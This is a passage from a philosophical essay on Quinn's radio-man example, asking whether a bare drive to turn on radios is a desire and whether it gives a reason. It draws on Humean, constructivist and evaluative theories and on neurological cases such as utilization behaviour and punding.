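Schroeder thinks that we should expect people to say this even if she has a weak reason. We talk about reasons to help one another decide, so anyone who hears of a reason assumes that it is worth taking into account. Nearly every action also has some tiny consideration in its favour, so saying that there is a reason is not very informative unless the reason is a good one. If that is right, the claim that there is a reason should sound less absurd when the speaker names the reason, and even less absurd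 when the speaker adds that it is a very poor one. Schroeder's example is the claim that you have a reason to eat your car. It does sound less absurd once he has added that the car contains the recommended daily allowance of iron, and that this is about as poor as reasons get and nobody should give it any weight in deciding what to do.

The same treatment works less well for the radio man. We can say that the radio's being off, with the knob within reach, is a feeble reason to turn it on. But people look for iron in food, whereas a radio's being off is a reason to turn it on only for someone who has a use for the radio.

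Quinn's case also differs from the car and the spacecraft because nothing counts against turning on the radio. The reasons against eating a car are so strong that a tiny reason in favour is never worth mentioning. With the radio, a tiny reason would be the only consideration, so it would settle what the man should do. He would be making a mistake, though a small one, if he walked past without turning it on. This is hard to believe, and Schroeder's explanation does not help, since a reason that settles what to do is worth mentioning. A Humean might reply that our reactions come from ordinary life, where even reaching for a knob takes some effort. This may be partly right, but then the reason should become easier to see as we imagine the task taking less effort.

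A strong drive raises a further problem. Suppose the man misses dinner and crosses the town in the rain to get to a radio. Proportionalism holds that a reason is weightier the stronger the desire behind it and the better the action promotes that desire, so it would give the radio man a weighty reason. Schroeder's explanation covers only weak ones. He rejects proportionalism and holds that a reason is weighty if it ought to carry weight in deliberation, however strongly the agent feels. *In Defence of Proportionalism* (2014) argues that his objections do not refute proportionalism, although it identifies a different fault in the view and suggests another account. A Humean who gives the man only a weak reason must explain why it is weak, and she cannot say that having the radios on is pointless. Schroeder himself admits that his reply to the objection has a drawback, since it accepts the counterintuitive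 result and tries to explain why the result seems worse than it is.

### Coherent people with strange ends

Sharon Street is a constructivist about reasons. As *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* explains, constructivists hold that facts about a person's reasons consist in what follows from that person's own judgments about reasons. If the Roman emperor Caligula judged that he had reason to torture people for fun, and this fitted perfectly with his other judgments, then on this view he would have a reason to do it. Critics take this as an objection. Street defends the possibility of such people, whom she calls ideally coherent eccentrics, and thinks they seem irrational partly because we imagine them in too little detail.

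Street's main example, in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), builds on a man invented by Derek Parfit. He cares about his future pain as other people do, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, and most people think this is plainly irrational. Street asks us to imagine Indy, whose indifference lasts through Tuesday itself. When the pain comes, he meets it calmly, like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. Indy is peculiar, but he isn't obviously making a mistake. A Humean may hope that the radio man would also look less irrational if we imagined his life in full.

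*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* replies that Indy seems sane because he does not really suffer on Tuesdays. The paper tests this with an imagined choice between intense suffering on Tuesday, produced by a machine that prevents any detachment, and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to Tuesday suffering as such. If he chooses Tuesday, he looks as irrational as Parfit's man did. We can easily make the same mistake with the radio man by imagining that he is fascinated by radios or feels some satisfaction when the sound comes on. These details make him easier to understand, but with them he no longer has a bare drive.

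On Street's theory, Quinn's radio man has no reason to turn on radios. Her eccentrics have reasons to pursue their strange ends because they judge that certain things are good or call for a response. The radio man makes no such judgment about radios. If he judged that a silent radio calls for someone to turn it on, and this cohered with the rest of what he thought, Street could say that he had a reason, however strange the rest of us found it. Quinn would agree that such a thought could make the action sensible from the man's point of view, but would add that the thought could be coherent and still false.

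### A yen to drink paint

Davidson used the example of a man with a yen to drink a can of paint to show that a person can want to do something without ever believing that it is worth doing. Smithies and Weiss quote Jonathan Dancy, who says that wanting to do something silly "does not make it less silly or a bit more sensible". They disagree. They think that the man's felt yen does give him a reason to drink the paint, but that if he knows the paint will make him sick, a much stronger reason not to drink it outweighs this one. If he had no reason to expect sickness, or no reason to care about it, the yen might be enough to make drinking the paint rational.

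As in McGinn's vertigo case, the harm would make any slight reason hard to notice, so suppose the paint is harmless and tasteless. Dancy would still say that drinking it is silly and that the yen changes nothing. Smithies and Weiss would say that Davidson's man has some reason to drink it if he feels drawn to it, but not if he has only a bare drive. On Schroeder's theory, he has some reason either way, if a bare drive is a desire. Quinn seems committed to agreeing with Dancy, because the man never thinks that any good will come of drinking the paint. So Smithies and Weiss agree with Quinn about the radio man but have to disagree with him about the yen.

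Dancy's remark is not much of an argument by itself, because an action can be silly on the whole even though something counts in its favour. His real argument, as Shemmer reconstructs it, has two premises. The first is that a desire cannot give a person a reason to keep that desire. The second is that a desire which gives no reason to keep it gives no reason to act on it. If both are true, no desire gives us a reason to bring about its object.

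Shemmer defends the second point as follows. Suppose that a desire is a person's only reason for doing something, and that she has no reason to keep the desire. Then it would not be irrational for her to will the desire away, which would also remove her reason to act. But a rational person cannot simply will away a reason when nothing else is at stake. So a desire that gives her a reason to act must also give her a reason to keep the desire. Shemmer thinks that Humeans should accept this and deny Dancy's first point, for which Dancy gives no argument.

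If Shemmer is right, a Humean who says that the radio man has a reason to turn on radios must also say that he has some reason to refuse a free pill, without side effects, that would permanently end his interest in them. This second claim seems even less plausible than the first. The Humean could deny that she is committed to it by pointing to ordinary cravings. If Anna craves peanuts, she seems to have some reason to eat them, yet it would not be irrational for her to take a pill that stops the craving. Shemmer answers that the craving gives Anna a reason only to avoid keeping it while ignoring it. She could do that by taking the pill, without eating any peanuts, so it is not a reason to eat them.

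### From no reason to no desire

The radio man may want to turn on radios even if he has no reason to. Smithies and Weiss conclude that he does not want to by relying on the claim that every basic desire gives some reason to act (the bridge premise). They restrict it to basic desires because a paranoid man's wish to avoid his neighbour gives him no reason to avoid her if it rests on irrational beliefs about her. If his beliefs were rational, they would already give him a reason, and the wish would not add another.

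There are four possible views, since the man may or may not have a desire and may or may not have a reason.

| View of the radio man | Who holds it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| He has a desire and a reason | Pineda-Oliva; also Schroeder's theory, if the state is a desire | Something counts in favour of turning on every radio, and he should do it whenever nothing counts against it |
| He has a desire but no reason | Open to Quinn, to Dancy, and to Humeans who say that only some desires give reasons | Its holders must say why other basic desires give reasons, or deny that any do |
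| He has neither | Smithies and Weiss | They need the bridge premise, and must deny that a man who plans and tries to turn on radios wants to |
| He has a reason but no desire | None of these writers | The reason would have to come from a state that is not a desire, or from some value in having radios on |

A Humean can hold that the radio man has a desire to turn on radios but no reason to do so. Shemmer says that most contemporary Humeans do not think every desire gives a reason. On the version he discusses, a desire gives a reason only if it is intrinsic, fully informed, and endorsed by the agent on the basis of rational deliberation. Following Michael Bratman, he takes endorsing a desire to involve having a policy of treating it as reason-giving, which must not conflict with the agent's other policies of this kind. Quinn does not mention any such policy, so this Humean can deny that the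 man's desire meets the condition. This view is harder to defend if the man does adopt the policy, because he needs no reason to adopt it, and so it invites the same doubt as a wish to be the sort of person who turns on radios.

Smithies and Weiss start from David Lewis's proposal that we can define mental states by the roles that ordinary thought gives them. In ordinary thought, they say, desires both move us to act and give us reasons to act, and nothing in Lewis's method favours the causal part of this role over the reason-giving part. They conclude that a state that gives no reasons is not a desire.

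This conclusion is too strong. Even if the ordinary idea of desire includes both motivating us and giving us reasons, a state might count as a desire while doing only one of these. Smithies and Weiss themselves say that a person could have a desire that does not motivate him at all. They therefore need a separate argument that every desire gives us a reason, even if it does not motivate us.

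## Reflexes, habits, compulsions and desires

Denying that a man wants radios on sounds odd if he plans his day around them, but not if his arm simply jerks toward the knob. So the claim that the radio man has no desire may depend on how much behaviour his state is supposed to produce. Quinn did not specify this, and his verdict about reasons did not require him to.

### What moves people besides desire

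A reflex is a movement that a stimulus sets off directly and that doesn't depend on any belief about what the movement will achieve. A puff of air makes Anna blink whether or not she thinks blinking will protect her eye. As Copp and Sobel point out, we are disposed to blink but do not normally want to, so a disposition to do something isn't always a desire to do it.

A habit looks more like action. Pineda-Oliva says that in childhood he acquired the habit of getting up and pacing when the phone rings and he answers it. Following psychologists who study habits, he says that a specific stimulus controls a habit and that the behaviour is always of the same stereotyped kind. His desire to visit Canada in August, by contrast, can show itself in all sorts of circumstances, even when nothing around him brings Canada to mind, and it might lead him to compare air fares one day and renew his passport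 the next.

An intention, unlike a desire, controls and monitors what a person does. Someone who wants to be rich may come to want to invest in shares, and so to want an account with a broker. But once he sets about opening the account, his intention produces the smaller intentions he needs and corrects his course when something goes wrong. Pineda-Oliva therefore thinks nobody can hold incompatible intentions at the same time. Anna can want both to go to the party and to stay at home, but she cannot intend to do both.

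Pineda-Oliva draws these distinctions to answer an objection that if desiring something is just being disposed to bring it about, habits and intentions seem to count as desires, which they are not. He replies that a desire is a disposition with its own characteristic causes and effects, and that "functional-motivational theory" might be a better name for his view. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the radio man harder for him to classify. Pineda-Oliva's radio man has a chip that makes him compulsively turn on every radio within reach. If the sight of a radio always produces the same turn of the wrist, the man has something like a habit by Pineda-Oliva's standard. Pineda-Oliva can call it a desire only if the man's behaviour is more flexible than that.

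A compulsion is a tendency that a person finds very hard to resist and that persists even when it damages other things she cares about. Her behaviour may still be flexible. A woman with a compulsion to wash her hands may be very resourceful about finding a tap in a strange town. Copp and Sobel would say that she has a compulsive desire, especially if the washing kept her from things that mattered more to her. According to Smithies and Weiss, a feeling of compulsion presents an action as inevitable without presenting it in a good light, as when someone has an irresistible urge to vomit. So we can call the radio man compulsive without deciding whether he wants the radios on.

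### Testing for a desire

The differences between these states suggest tests that should give different results depending on whether the radio man has only a triggered tendency (the thin reading) or pursues his end flexibly (the thick reading).

| Test | Thin reading | Thick reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to belief: tell him the knob is a dummy and the real switch is on the wall | His hand still goes to the knob | He goes to the wall |
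| New means: tie his right hand behind his back | His right arm strains against the rope | He uses his left hand, or asks a passer-by |
| Planning: tell him he will pass a shop full of silent radios tomorrow | Nothing happens until he sees them | He leaves home early |
| Noticing: put a small radio in a crowded room | He responds only if it happens to catch his eye | He soon spots it, because he is on the lookout |
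| Trading: offer him a concert ticket if he leaves the radio alone | The offer has no effect, or merely distracts him | He accepts if the concert is good enough |

Smithies and Weiss test for belief in a different way, with an example in which the radios are wired to explosives. A man who stays out of the room is not acting on a mere reflex, but he must both believe this and care more about staying alive than about the radios, so the example tests two things at once. A man who went in anyway might believe it too and just want the radios on very badly. The dummy knob is a cleaner test because it changes only his view of how to turn the radio on.

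The test of new means also helps us work out what the man is aiming at. If he only ever turns knobs, we cannot tell whether his state is directed at the radio's being on, at the click, or at the movement of his wrist. Suppose a timer turns the radio on just before he reaches it. If he stops, his aim was to have the radio on. If he switches it off and on again, he was aiming at something else. Without such a result, we cannot use Stalnaker's definition to say what he desires.

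Not every desire passes every test. The small child in Copp and Sobel's example wants her mother to cuddle her, but she does not plan for it the day before. Someone with a strong desire may refuse every trade we offer, and someone with a faint one may never look out for opportunities to satisfy it. Sensitivity to belief and the use of new means seem more central, because without them it is hard to say that the behaviour has a goal. Even a child who cannot plan will hold up her arms, and if that fails she will cry. None of the tests requires the subject to be human, so we can also try them on a dog or a machine.

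### Which reading fits Quinn's words?

Copp and Sobel compare the man on the thin reading to someone who is trying not to blink but feels impelled to. What he does may not even be an action. A Humean can therefore agree with Scanlon that he does not want to turn on radios, but she need not agree that he lacks a thought in favour of doing so. Copp and Sobel think he lacks "a thick enough pattern of dispositions of the right kind". They do not say how thick the pattern must be, and there may be no sharp threshold.

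On the thick reading, Copp and Sobel say without hesitation that the radio man turns on radios intentionally, and they ask why he would go from one radio to the next if he had no desire to. Smithies and Weiss can answer by appealing to a broad class of motivational states that combine with representations of the world to produce behaviour, in unconscious creatures as well as conscious ones. The radio man's state belongs to this class and explains what he does, but Smithies and Weiss reserve the word "desire" for states that also give reasons. So his intelligent behaviour shows that he has a motivational state with a goal, but it does not by itself show that every such state is a desire. Still, most people who watched him hunting for the wall switch would say that he wanted the radio on, and Smithies and Weiss have to explain why this natural description is wrong.

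Quinn's word "try" counts against the thin reading, and so do two of his other phrases. He asks whether the state rationalizes "my choices", and nobody chooses a reflex. Later he says that being set up to head in a certain direction cannot rationalize "my Will's going along with the setup". This implies that the man could refuse to go along, whereas someone whose arm shoots out cannot.

But the trigger in Quinn's case is the man's perception that a nearby radio is off, and nothing in the passage suggests that he seeks out radios or thinks about them when there are none around. The phrase "all other things being equal" doesn't show that he weighs radios against his other ends, either. A fragile glass breaks when struck, other things being equal, and it has no ends to weigh. Quinn's words best fit a man who is flexible about how he turns on a radio once he has seen it, and would look for the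 wall switch if he had to, but who otherwise has no interest in radios and would not leave home early to pass a shop that had one.

If so, the state Quinn describes may be a disposition to acquire desires rather than a single lasting desire. Pineda-Oliva makes a similar point about loving chocolate. A desire to eat some chocolate normally ends once it is satisfied, but the love of chocolate remains and produces another desire on another day. He concludes that loving chocolate is a tendency to form desires and not itself a desire. The radio man's state could likewise produce a new motive each time he saw a silent radio, and the motive would end when the radio came on. This would give a different answer to the question Quinn left open, but it would not settle the dispute. Each short-lived motive would still be a bare drive, and we could still ask whether it was a desire and whether it gave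 the man a reason.

### Urges that people disown

Copp and Sobel don't think we should take the radio man at face value if he says he has no desire to turn on radios. Ex-smokers who feel an urge to smoke often say they have no desire for a cigarette, meaning that they do not endorse the urge. Similarly, we would point out to the radio man that he had been turning on radios all day, and take him to mean that he wished he could stop.

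Pineda-Oliva's drug addict is a similar case, but his claim that she wants not to want the drug goes further than Copp and Sobel's suggestion. A person can fail to endorse an urge without wanting to get rid of it, as someone might be indifferent to his own habit of humming. Pineda-Oliva's reading suits a Radioman who loathes what he does, but it requires adding a second desire, the desire not to have the first.

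People can be wrong about what they want. Copp and Sobel borrow Michael Smith's example of a vain man who walks out of his way to buy his newspaper at a stand with a mirror. He would sincerely deny that he goes there to look at himself, but his route suggests that he does. If this account of him is right, a sincere denial cannot outweigh a clear enough pattern of behaviour.

The smoker and the addict are less help with Quinn's own case. Part of our reason for being confident that the smoker wants a cigarette is that he craves one, and his mind keeps going back to it. Experiments that separate wanting from liking suggest that he may crave it without enjoying it much. Quinn's man has no such feeling, as far as we know. When he says that he has no desire to turn on radios, he may be reporting that he feels no pull towards them, rather than disowning a desire. If we say that he wants them on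 anyway, we assume that behaviour is enough for desire. Copp and Sobel's suggestion works better for Scanlon's version, in which the man feels an urge.

### Patients who use whatever they see

Neurologists have described people rather like the radio man. François Lhermitte reported five of them in *'Utilization behaviour' and its relation to lesions of the frontal lobes* (1983). All had frontal lobe damage, and when he presented them with everyday objects, they grasped the objects and used them. In *The anarchic hand syndrome and utilization behavior* (2007), the philosopher Pacherie recounts how one patient put on a pair of glasses that the examiner had placed in front of him. He was then given a second pair and a third, and ended up wearing all three.

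These patients can do quite complicated things. Lhermitte told one that an apartment was a museum. The man began to comment on the pictures, noticed a hammer and nails, and hung a painting that had been on the floor. Iaccarino, Chieffi and Iavarone (2014), in *Utilization Behavior*, distinguish utilization behaviour from the groping reflex, in which an object seems to draw the patient's hand like a magnet, because the movements in utilization behaviour have a goal. But a patient can carry out an action skilfully without being flexible in pursuing an end. According to Pacherie, the patients become inert and apathetic when nothing around them prompts them to act. They would fail the tests of planning and noticing. Someone who wanted to wear glasses would stop after putting on one pair, but the man in three pairs did not.

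Lhermitte's method has a weakness, since a patient who is handed an object may think he is supposed to use it. Shallice, Burgess and colleagues addressed this in *The origins of utilization behaviour* (1989) by giving a patient other tasks and leaving objects nearby without drawing his attention to them. He still picked them up and used them, most often between tasks. They proposed that the sight of an object activates a routine for using it, and that damage has weakened the system that normally keeps such routines in check. This resembles Quinn's "all other things being equal", because the patient uses the object unless he is busy with something else. But the task may prevent the routine from running without his judging that the task matters more.

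Later results depend heavily on the method. Besnard, Allain and colleagues (2010), in *Utilization behavior*, studied 25 patients with frontal damage, 10 with damage further back and 35 healthy people. They added a third procedure, in which people describe everyday activities while the examiner uncovers objects, and found that it revealed the behaviour efficiently. Iaccarino and colleagues report that in another study by the same group, 12 of 30 frontal patients showed the behaviour under this procedure and 3 under Lhermitte's, but none did when the objects were left nearby. The group suggested that patients respond partly to what they think the examiner intends.

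The patients also told Lhermitte that they thought they had to use the objects, or that he wanted them to. If they really acted on such thoughts, they did not have bare drives, because a thought that one is supposed to do something counts in favour of doing it. But they may have made up these explanations afterwards. Iaccarino and colleagues say that a patient will claim he wanted to do what he did. Pacherie, however, argues that these patients can no longer form intentions of their own, and so can no longer experience an action as unwilled. Their lack of surprise is therefore poor evidence of a desire.

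Anarchic hand fits the thin reading better. In this condition, one hand makes purposeful movements that the patient does not intend and cannot stop. Patients say the hand will not do what they want. We believe them, though we doubted the ex-smoker, because the tendency is confined to one limb and they struggle against it with the rest of their body. We would not expect a patient to use the good hand to finish what the other had started.

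### Punding

Some people who take drugs for Parkinson's disease spend hours sorting, collecting or dismantling things for no purpose. Doctors call this punding. *Punding Behavior as a Red Flag for Dementia* (2021) cites Friedman's 1994 description of a 65-year-old man who kept adding up tables of numbers for no obvious reason. He was taking levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. *Compulsive Drumming Induced by Dopamine Agonists in Parkinson’s Disease* (2013), by Vitale, Trojano and colleagues, describes a man who developed an irrepressible need to drum after starting pramipexole, a drug that mimics dopamine.

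Estimates of the prevalence of punding range from 1.4% of Parkinson's patients in general to 14% of those on higher doses of levodopa, according to *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease* (2026). In *Patterns of Neuropsychological Profile and Cortical Thinning in Parkinson’s Disease with Punding* (2015), 10 of 186 patients reported punding on a questionnaire. In eight of the ten, it was closely related to a former job or hobby, and in seven it began around the time of a change in medication. Ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the link with former jobs and hobbies suggests that punding is partly habitual.

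The 2026 review says that reward and pleasure are not the main motives and that patients often find the activity unrewarding, which makes them sound much like the radio man. The same review says that patients may not realize that anything is wrong, whereas *Impulsive and Compulsive Behaviors in Parkinson's Disease* (2014) says that they know the behaviour is senseless and that even injuring themselves does not make them stop. Patients who do know this resemble the radio man in the case Smithies and Weiss imagine, where he reflects on what he is doing and finds nothing in its favour.

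Punding fits the thick reading in one way, since patients become irritable or anxious when someone interrupts them, and objecting to obstacles is one of Copp and Sobel's marks of desire. It fails the trading test, because patients give up sleep and neglect their families for it. It also seems to lack a goal. The radio man is finished when the radio is on, but no result would count as success for someone who repeatedly takes a clock apart and reassembles it.

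Punding is not a bare drive either, because the patients feel something. The 2014 review describes an intense fascination with the objects, and a person who is anxious when interrupted has some reason to carry on, if only to avoid the anxiety. Quinn's man is supposed to feel no discomfort while a radio stays off. If we enrich his disposition so that he objects when someone blocks his way, we have to imagine him pushing past or looking for another door without feeling any annoyance.

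## Does wanting something require seeing good in it?

The radio man sees nothing good in having radios on, however resourceful we make him. Defenders of the evaluative theory of desire think this is why he does not want them on. Quinn also proposed adding a thought about what is good, but he did so because the man's state did not make his action sensible. Such a thought might make the action sensible without giving him a desire. For example, someone who believes exercise would do her good has a reason to exercise, but she may not want to.

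The evaluative theorist has to say what kind of "seeing good" turns a drive into a desire. The theorist could require the man to believe that having radios on is good, or require that it seem good to him whatever he believes. On Scanlon's proposal, the man's attention would have to keep returning to apparent reasons for turning radios on.

### Believing that it is good

Suppose a philosopher whom the radio man trusts tells him that a radio's being on is good in itself, and he believes her. By Quinn's standard, this evaluative belief makes it sensible for him to turn on radios, but he may be no keener on them than before. Lauria and Deonna, in *The Nature of Desire* (2017), report a similar case from Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker. Pollyanna has lost hope and comes to believe that being in jail is good after all, but she does not desire to be there. So adding an evaluative belief does not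 seem to be enough for desire.

Such a belief does not seem necessary for desire either. Daniel Friedrich, another contributor to the collection, describes Nina, a nihilist who is convinced that nothing has any value but wants some fries. A defender of the belief view can insist that Nina must believe the fries are good, since she wants them. We allowed that a vain man's route past the mirror could outweigh his denials, because it was evidence against what he said. But everything Nina does makes sense if she simply wants fries, so the only reason to attribute the extra belief to her is that the belief view requires it.

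Small children are a harder case for the belief view. According to Friedrich, believing that something is good involves thinking that there are reasons for people to want or like it, beyond simply wanting or liking it. A toddler who wants a glittering toy has no such thought. She may believe the toy will be fun, but that is not a belief about reasons. A defender of the belief view could deny that toddlers have desires, but would need grounds other than the view itself.

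### Seeming good

Dennis Stampe proposed in 1987 that "desire is a kind of perception" in which the thing wanted seems good, and Oddie defends a version of this view. The two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion look unequal even to someone who has measured them and knows that they are the same length. Perhaps a cigarette can similarly go on seeming good to an ex-smoker after she has concluded that there is nothing good about it. An evaluative appearance can persist against a person's judgment, so Nina's fries can seem good to her even though she believes that nothing is good.

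On this view, the radio man has a desire only if having a radio on seems good to him, as it does to Oddie's Radiowoman. He need not believe that it is good, and he might even know that a demon's chip makes it seem so. Oddie thinks this knowledge could remove the reason that the appearance would otherwise give him, just as someone who knows that two lines only look unequal has no reason to think they are unequal. But having radios on would still seem good to him, so he would still want them on. He would then have a desire without a reason, which Smithies and Weiss rule out for basic desires.

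Oddie argues for the view partly on the grounds that we need evidence about what is good. Formal principles cannot supply it. For example, the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C does not show that anything is better than anything else. The evidence has to come from states in which things seem good to us without our already believing that they are, and desires are plentiful and do not require such beliefs. Baker doubts that this solves any problem. We could treat our intuitions about value as the evidence instead, and telling someone who doubts their reliability that they are also motives does not help. A Humean can treat desires as evidence too. If people whose minds work well mostly pursue good things, their desires are a sign of what is good even if they represent nothing as good, much as dark clouds are a sign of rain.

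Oddie also argues from the idea that a thing is good just when favouring it is a fitting response. If a demon threatens to wreck the world unless you admire him, you ought to admire him, but he is not admirable. So a response you ought to have may not be fitting. Oddie concludes that a response is fitting when it represents its object accurately, and that favouring something must therefore involve representing it as good. If desires are appearances of goodness, they are well suited to be the favouring response. But a Humean can accept this account of fittingness and deny that favouring, in this sense, is the same as desiring.

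In an earlier book, Oddie appealed to what wanting feels like. He wrote that what he desires has a "magnetic appeal" and presents itself as needing to be pursued, and that the good just is what needs to be pursued. Baker calls this a pun on "needs", since a man who says after a hard day that he needs a beer is not reporting a requirement of practical reason. When Baker wants something, he notices a vague nagging sensation, and he thinks whether we interpret it as an impression of goodness depends on the theory we already hold. He concludes that introspection supports neither side. Oddie now thinks less of the argument too, because even if being good is the same as needing to be pursued, something can seem to need pursuing without seeming good.

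Another argument appeals to what makes sense to the agent. Mark Johnston imagines having a strong urge to turn doorknobs counterclockwise, with no interest in opening doors or in how the knobs feel. He thinks he would find his own behaviour unintelligible unless something about it appealed to him. Baker imagines someone with this urge who also feels that there is a reason to turn the knob but still believes there is none. The feeling would only make him wonder why he kept acting on it when he knew it was misleading. Döring and Eker argue that the radio man would be more puzzling if he thought well of switching on radios, because we would then have to explain that opinion too. Lauria and Deonna reply that an action can be odd and still have some justification. That seems right about Radiowoman, who does not distrust her impression, but less clear about Baker's knob-turner, who does. The argument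 is mainly about whether the action makes sense, though, and people can want to do things that make no sense to them.

### Creatures without the concept of goodness

If things have to seem good to whoever wants them, we need to explain how a rat can want to get away from a cat. Timothy Schroeder (not the Schroeder who defends weak reasons) objects that rats have desires but seem to have neither the concept of goodness nor any perception of it. Oddie replies that something can appear a certain way to a creature that lacks the concept for it. When his cat Cloudy stares at an empty food bowl, the bowl looks empty to Cloudy, whether or not he has the concept of emptiness. People can see many more shades of colour than they have concepts for. In the same way, the empty bowl can seem unsatisfactory to Cloudy, and food can seem good to him, even if he cannot think that anything is good.

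This is a good reply to the objection about concepts, but it leaves open what makes Cloudy's state an appearance of goodness in particular. Baker assumes that what a state represents depends on what it does. To represent things as good or bad, an animal would have to do more than pursue some and avoid others. It would have to show that it regarded some ends as worth pursuing and others as unworthy, and cats don't show this. Baker allows that there may be another way to explain what a state represents, but he thinks defenders of the appearance view have to provide it.

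The radio man makes this demand harder to meet. If Cloudy's meowing and trips to the bowl are enough for food to seem good to him, then radios should also seem good to a man who plans routes to them and looks for the wall switch. If they are not enough, Oddie must find something that the cat has and the man lacks. The obvious candidate is the feeling of hunger, but if a feeling distinguishes them, it is no longer clear that the difference has anything to do with goodness.

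Friedrich raises a further objection that applies to beliefs and appearances alike. Suppose that having flowers on one's grave is neither good nor bad. Anyone who believes it is good is mistaken, and anyone to whom it appears good is under an illusion. But a person who merely wants flowers on her grave has made no mistake, and if challenged she can say that this is simply what she wants. Oddie accepts what Friedrich finds implausible, that such a desire can be in error, since he says that Radiowoman's desire misrepresents the value of radios. He can soften this by comparing desires to views of a landscape, which differ from place to place without anyone being wrong. The comparison helps when people want different good things, but not with the flowers, which by hypothesis are not good from any viewpoint.

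### Attention that keeps returning to reasons

Scanlon describes a man who eagerly looks through newspaper advertisements for computers. He keeps thinking about the new models, and their features strike him as reasons to buy one. Scanlon calls this a desire in the "directed-attention" sense. As Copp and Sobel quote the definition, a person has such a desire that P if the thought of P "keeps occurring to him or her in a favorable light", that is, if the person's attention goes insistently to considerations that seem to count in favour of P. The person need not judge that these are good reasons, so an ex-smoker can want a cigarette in this sense too.

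Scanlon offers this as an account of what we ordinarily mean by desire. He also thinks that the apparent reasons are what motivate us. A thirsty person drinks because the pleasure of relieving her thirst seems to her to be a reason for drinking, and she needs no further motivation. For the radio man to have a desire, then, he would have to keep noticing the silence and the lack of music, and these would have to seem to him to be reasons for turning the radio on.

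Scanlon's condition is more demanding than Oddie's, because he says that seeming to see a reason is not "preconceptual" and involves at least a vague use of some evaluative category. He therefore cannot give Oddie's reply about cats. Copp and Sobel point out that a very young child can want its mother to pick it up long before it has the concept of a reason. Scanlon answers that there are urges without concepts, but that they do not fit well with what we ordinarily mean by a desire. Copp and Sobel find this hard to accept, since nobody thinks it bizarre to say that a baby wants a cuddle. They also note that Scanlon says only that seeing something good is essential in "the most common cases of desire". If there are less common cases without it, the radio man could be one of them. Their objection seems decisive against requiring directed attention for every desire, though Scanlon may have described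 a kind of desire that adults often have.

Copp and Sobel also deny that directed attention is enough for desire. They begin with a man who merely feels impelled to turn on radios, and they add a recurring thought that it would be nice if all the radios were on. Even with no radio in sight, his attention goes to the silence and the absence of talk, and he keeps thinking that these are reasons to turn one on. Copp and Sobel say he sounds obsessed. He might insist that he is not even tempted to turn on radios, and want professional help to get rid of the thought, which a brain tumour might be causing. The computer enthusiast could likewise be compulsively preoccupied with computers without wanting to own one.

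Scanlon could reply that a thought can run through a man's head like a tune without anything seeming to him to be a reason. But even if the silence does strike the man as a reason, his urge is not connected to his thoughts. The silence is not why he turns on the radio, and he would turn it on even if the thoughts stopped. Scanlon could add that the apparent reasons must guide the man, so that he plans and acts on them. He would then seem much more like someone who wants the radios on. But the planning may be what makes the difference, as Copp and Sobel believe.

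The same objection applies if an appearance of goodness merely accompanies a reflex. If a man's arm shot out at every radio, and radios also happened to seem good to him, we would not yet know that he wanted to turn them on. The objection shows that a drive and an evaluation can occur together without constituting a desire, but it does not settle whether a desire could exist without any evaluation, which the radio man is supposed to help us decide.

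### Are evaluations more dispositions?

Like Quinn's added thought, Scanlon's seeming reasons may themselves be functional states, and Copp and Sobel argue that he is badly placed to deny it. Scanlon says that attitudes such as belief and intention, which a rational person adjusts to her judgments about reasons, involve complicated sets of dispositions to think and react. If taking something to be a reason is also a set of dispositions, he cannot deny that the radio man has a desire on the ground that his state consists only of dispositions, since an evaluation would only add more of them.

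The evaluative theorist can accept that evaluating something is a matter of having certain dispositions, and reply that the radio man may lack the right ones. Someone who thinks it good for radios to be on will be disposed to recommend it to her friends, to be glad when a stranger turns one on, and to reconsider if she hears an argument against it. The radio man may do none of these things, even on the thick reading. So functionalism about evaluation answers the complaint that his state is "merely functional", but it does not refute the claim that he lacks an evaluation.

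Functionalism does bring the two views closer together. Copp and Sobel think that the man, on the thin reading, has too few dispositions of the right kind to have a desire. A functionalist who holds the evaluative theory thinks this is true of him on both readings. The two sides disagree only about whether the required dispositions must include those that make up an evaluation. The example of the baby who wants a cuddle suggests that they need not, at least if evaluating something requires dispositions as sophisticated as recommending and reconsidering it.

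### Wanting what one already has

Desires seem to end when people believe they have got what they wanted, a pattern philosophers call the death of desire. Pineda-Oliva uses this pattern to object to evaluative theories, because there is no obvious reason why the thing people wanted should stop seeming good at the same moment. A man who wants to speak to his boss about a wage increase no longer wants to once he knows he has spoken to her, but he may still regard it as a good thing to have done.

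The argument is weaker against the proposal about the radio man than it looks. As Oddie points out, it counts against the claim that we desire whatever seems good to us. But explaining why the radio man has no desire requires only the converse, that whatever we desire seems good to us, and the argument does not count against that. A theorist who accepts that an appearance of goodness is only part of a desire can use the other part to explain why desires end.

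Oddie distinguishes two senses of "desire" to explain how desires end. In the thin sense, which is unrelated to the thin reading of the radio man, to desire something is just to prefer that it be the case, and this preference can last through any change of belief. A prospective desire combines this preference with uncertainty about whether the thing is or will be the case. Oddie's example is Héloise, who hopes that God exists without knowing whether he does. An argument persuades her that he does, and she feels deeply satisfied. Later another argument persuades her that he does not, and she feels frustrated. She prefers throughout that God exist, but her prospective desire ended when she first became certain.

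Pineda-Oliva makes three objections to Oddie's view. First, he thinks that all desires end when people believe they are fulfilled, including long-lasting ones. Someone who has been healthy so far can still want a long and healthy life, but only because most of it is yet to come. Second, he says that Oddie makes prospective desires end by definition, when their ending ought to follow from the nature of desire. Third, someone forced to choose between two things she dislikes may prefer one without desiring it. The third objection is the least persuasive, because Oddie is talking about preferring that something be so to its not being so. A patient who prefers having a tooth out to keeping it does, in an ordinary sense, want it out. The second is better, since Oddie gives a name to the desires that end without saying much about why uncertainty should matter to them.

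Pineda-Oliva thinks the motivational theory has no such trouble, because nobody is disposed to bring about what she believes is already so. But he also holds that a disposition can persist when nothing triggers it, which is why Anna still wants to pass her exam when she is asleep. Suppose the sight of a silent radio triggers the radio man's disposition. When the radio comes on, the trigger is gone, but the disposition may be unchanged, and he will turn the radio on again if it goes off. The motivational theorist needs a further reason to say that his desire has ended rather than become inactive. So this argument does not clearly favour the motivational theory over Oddie's.

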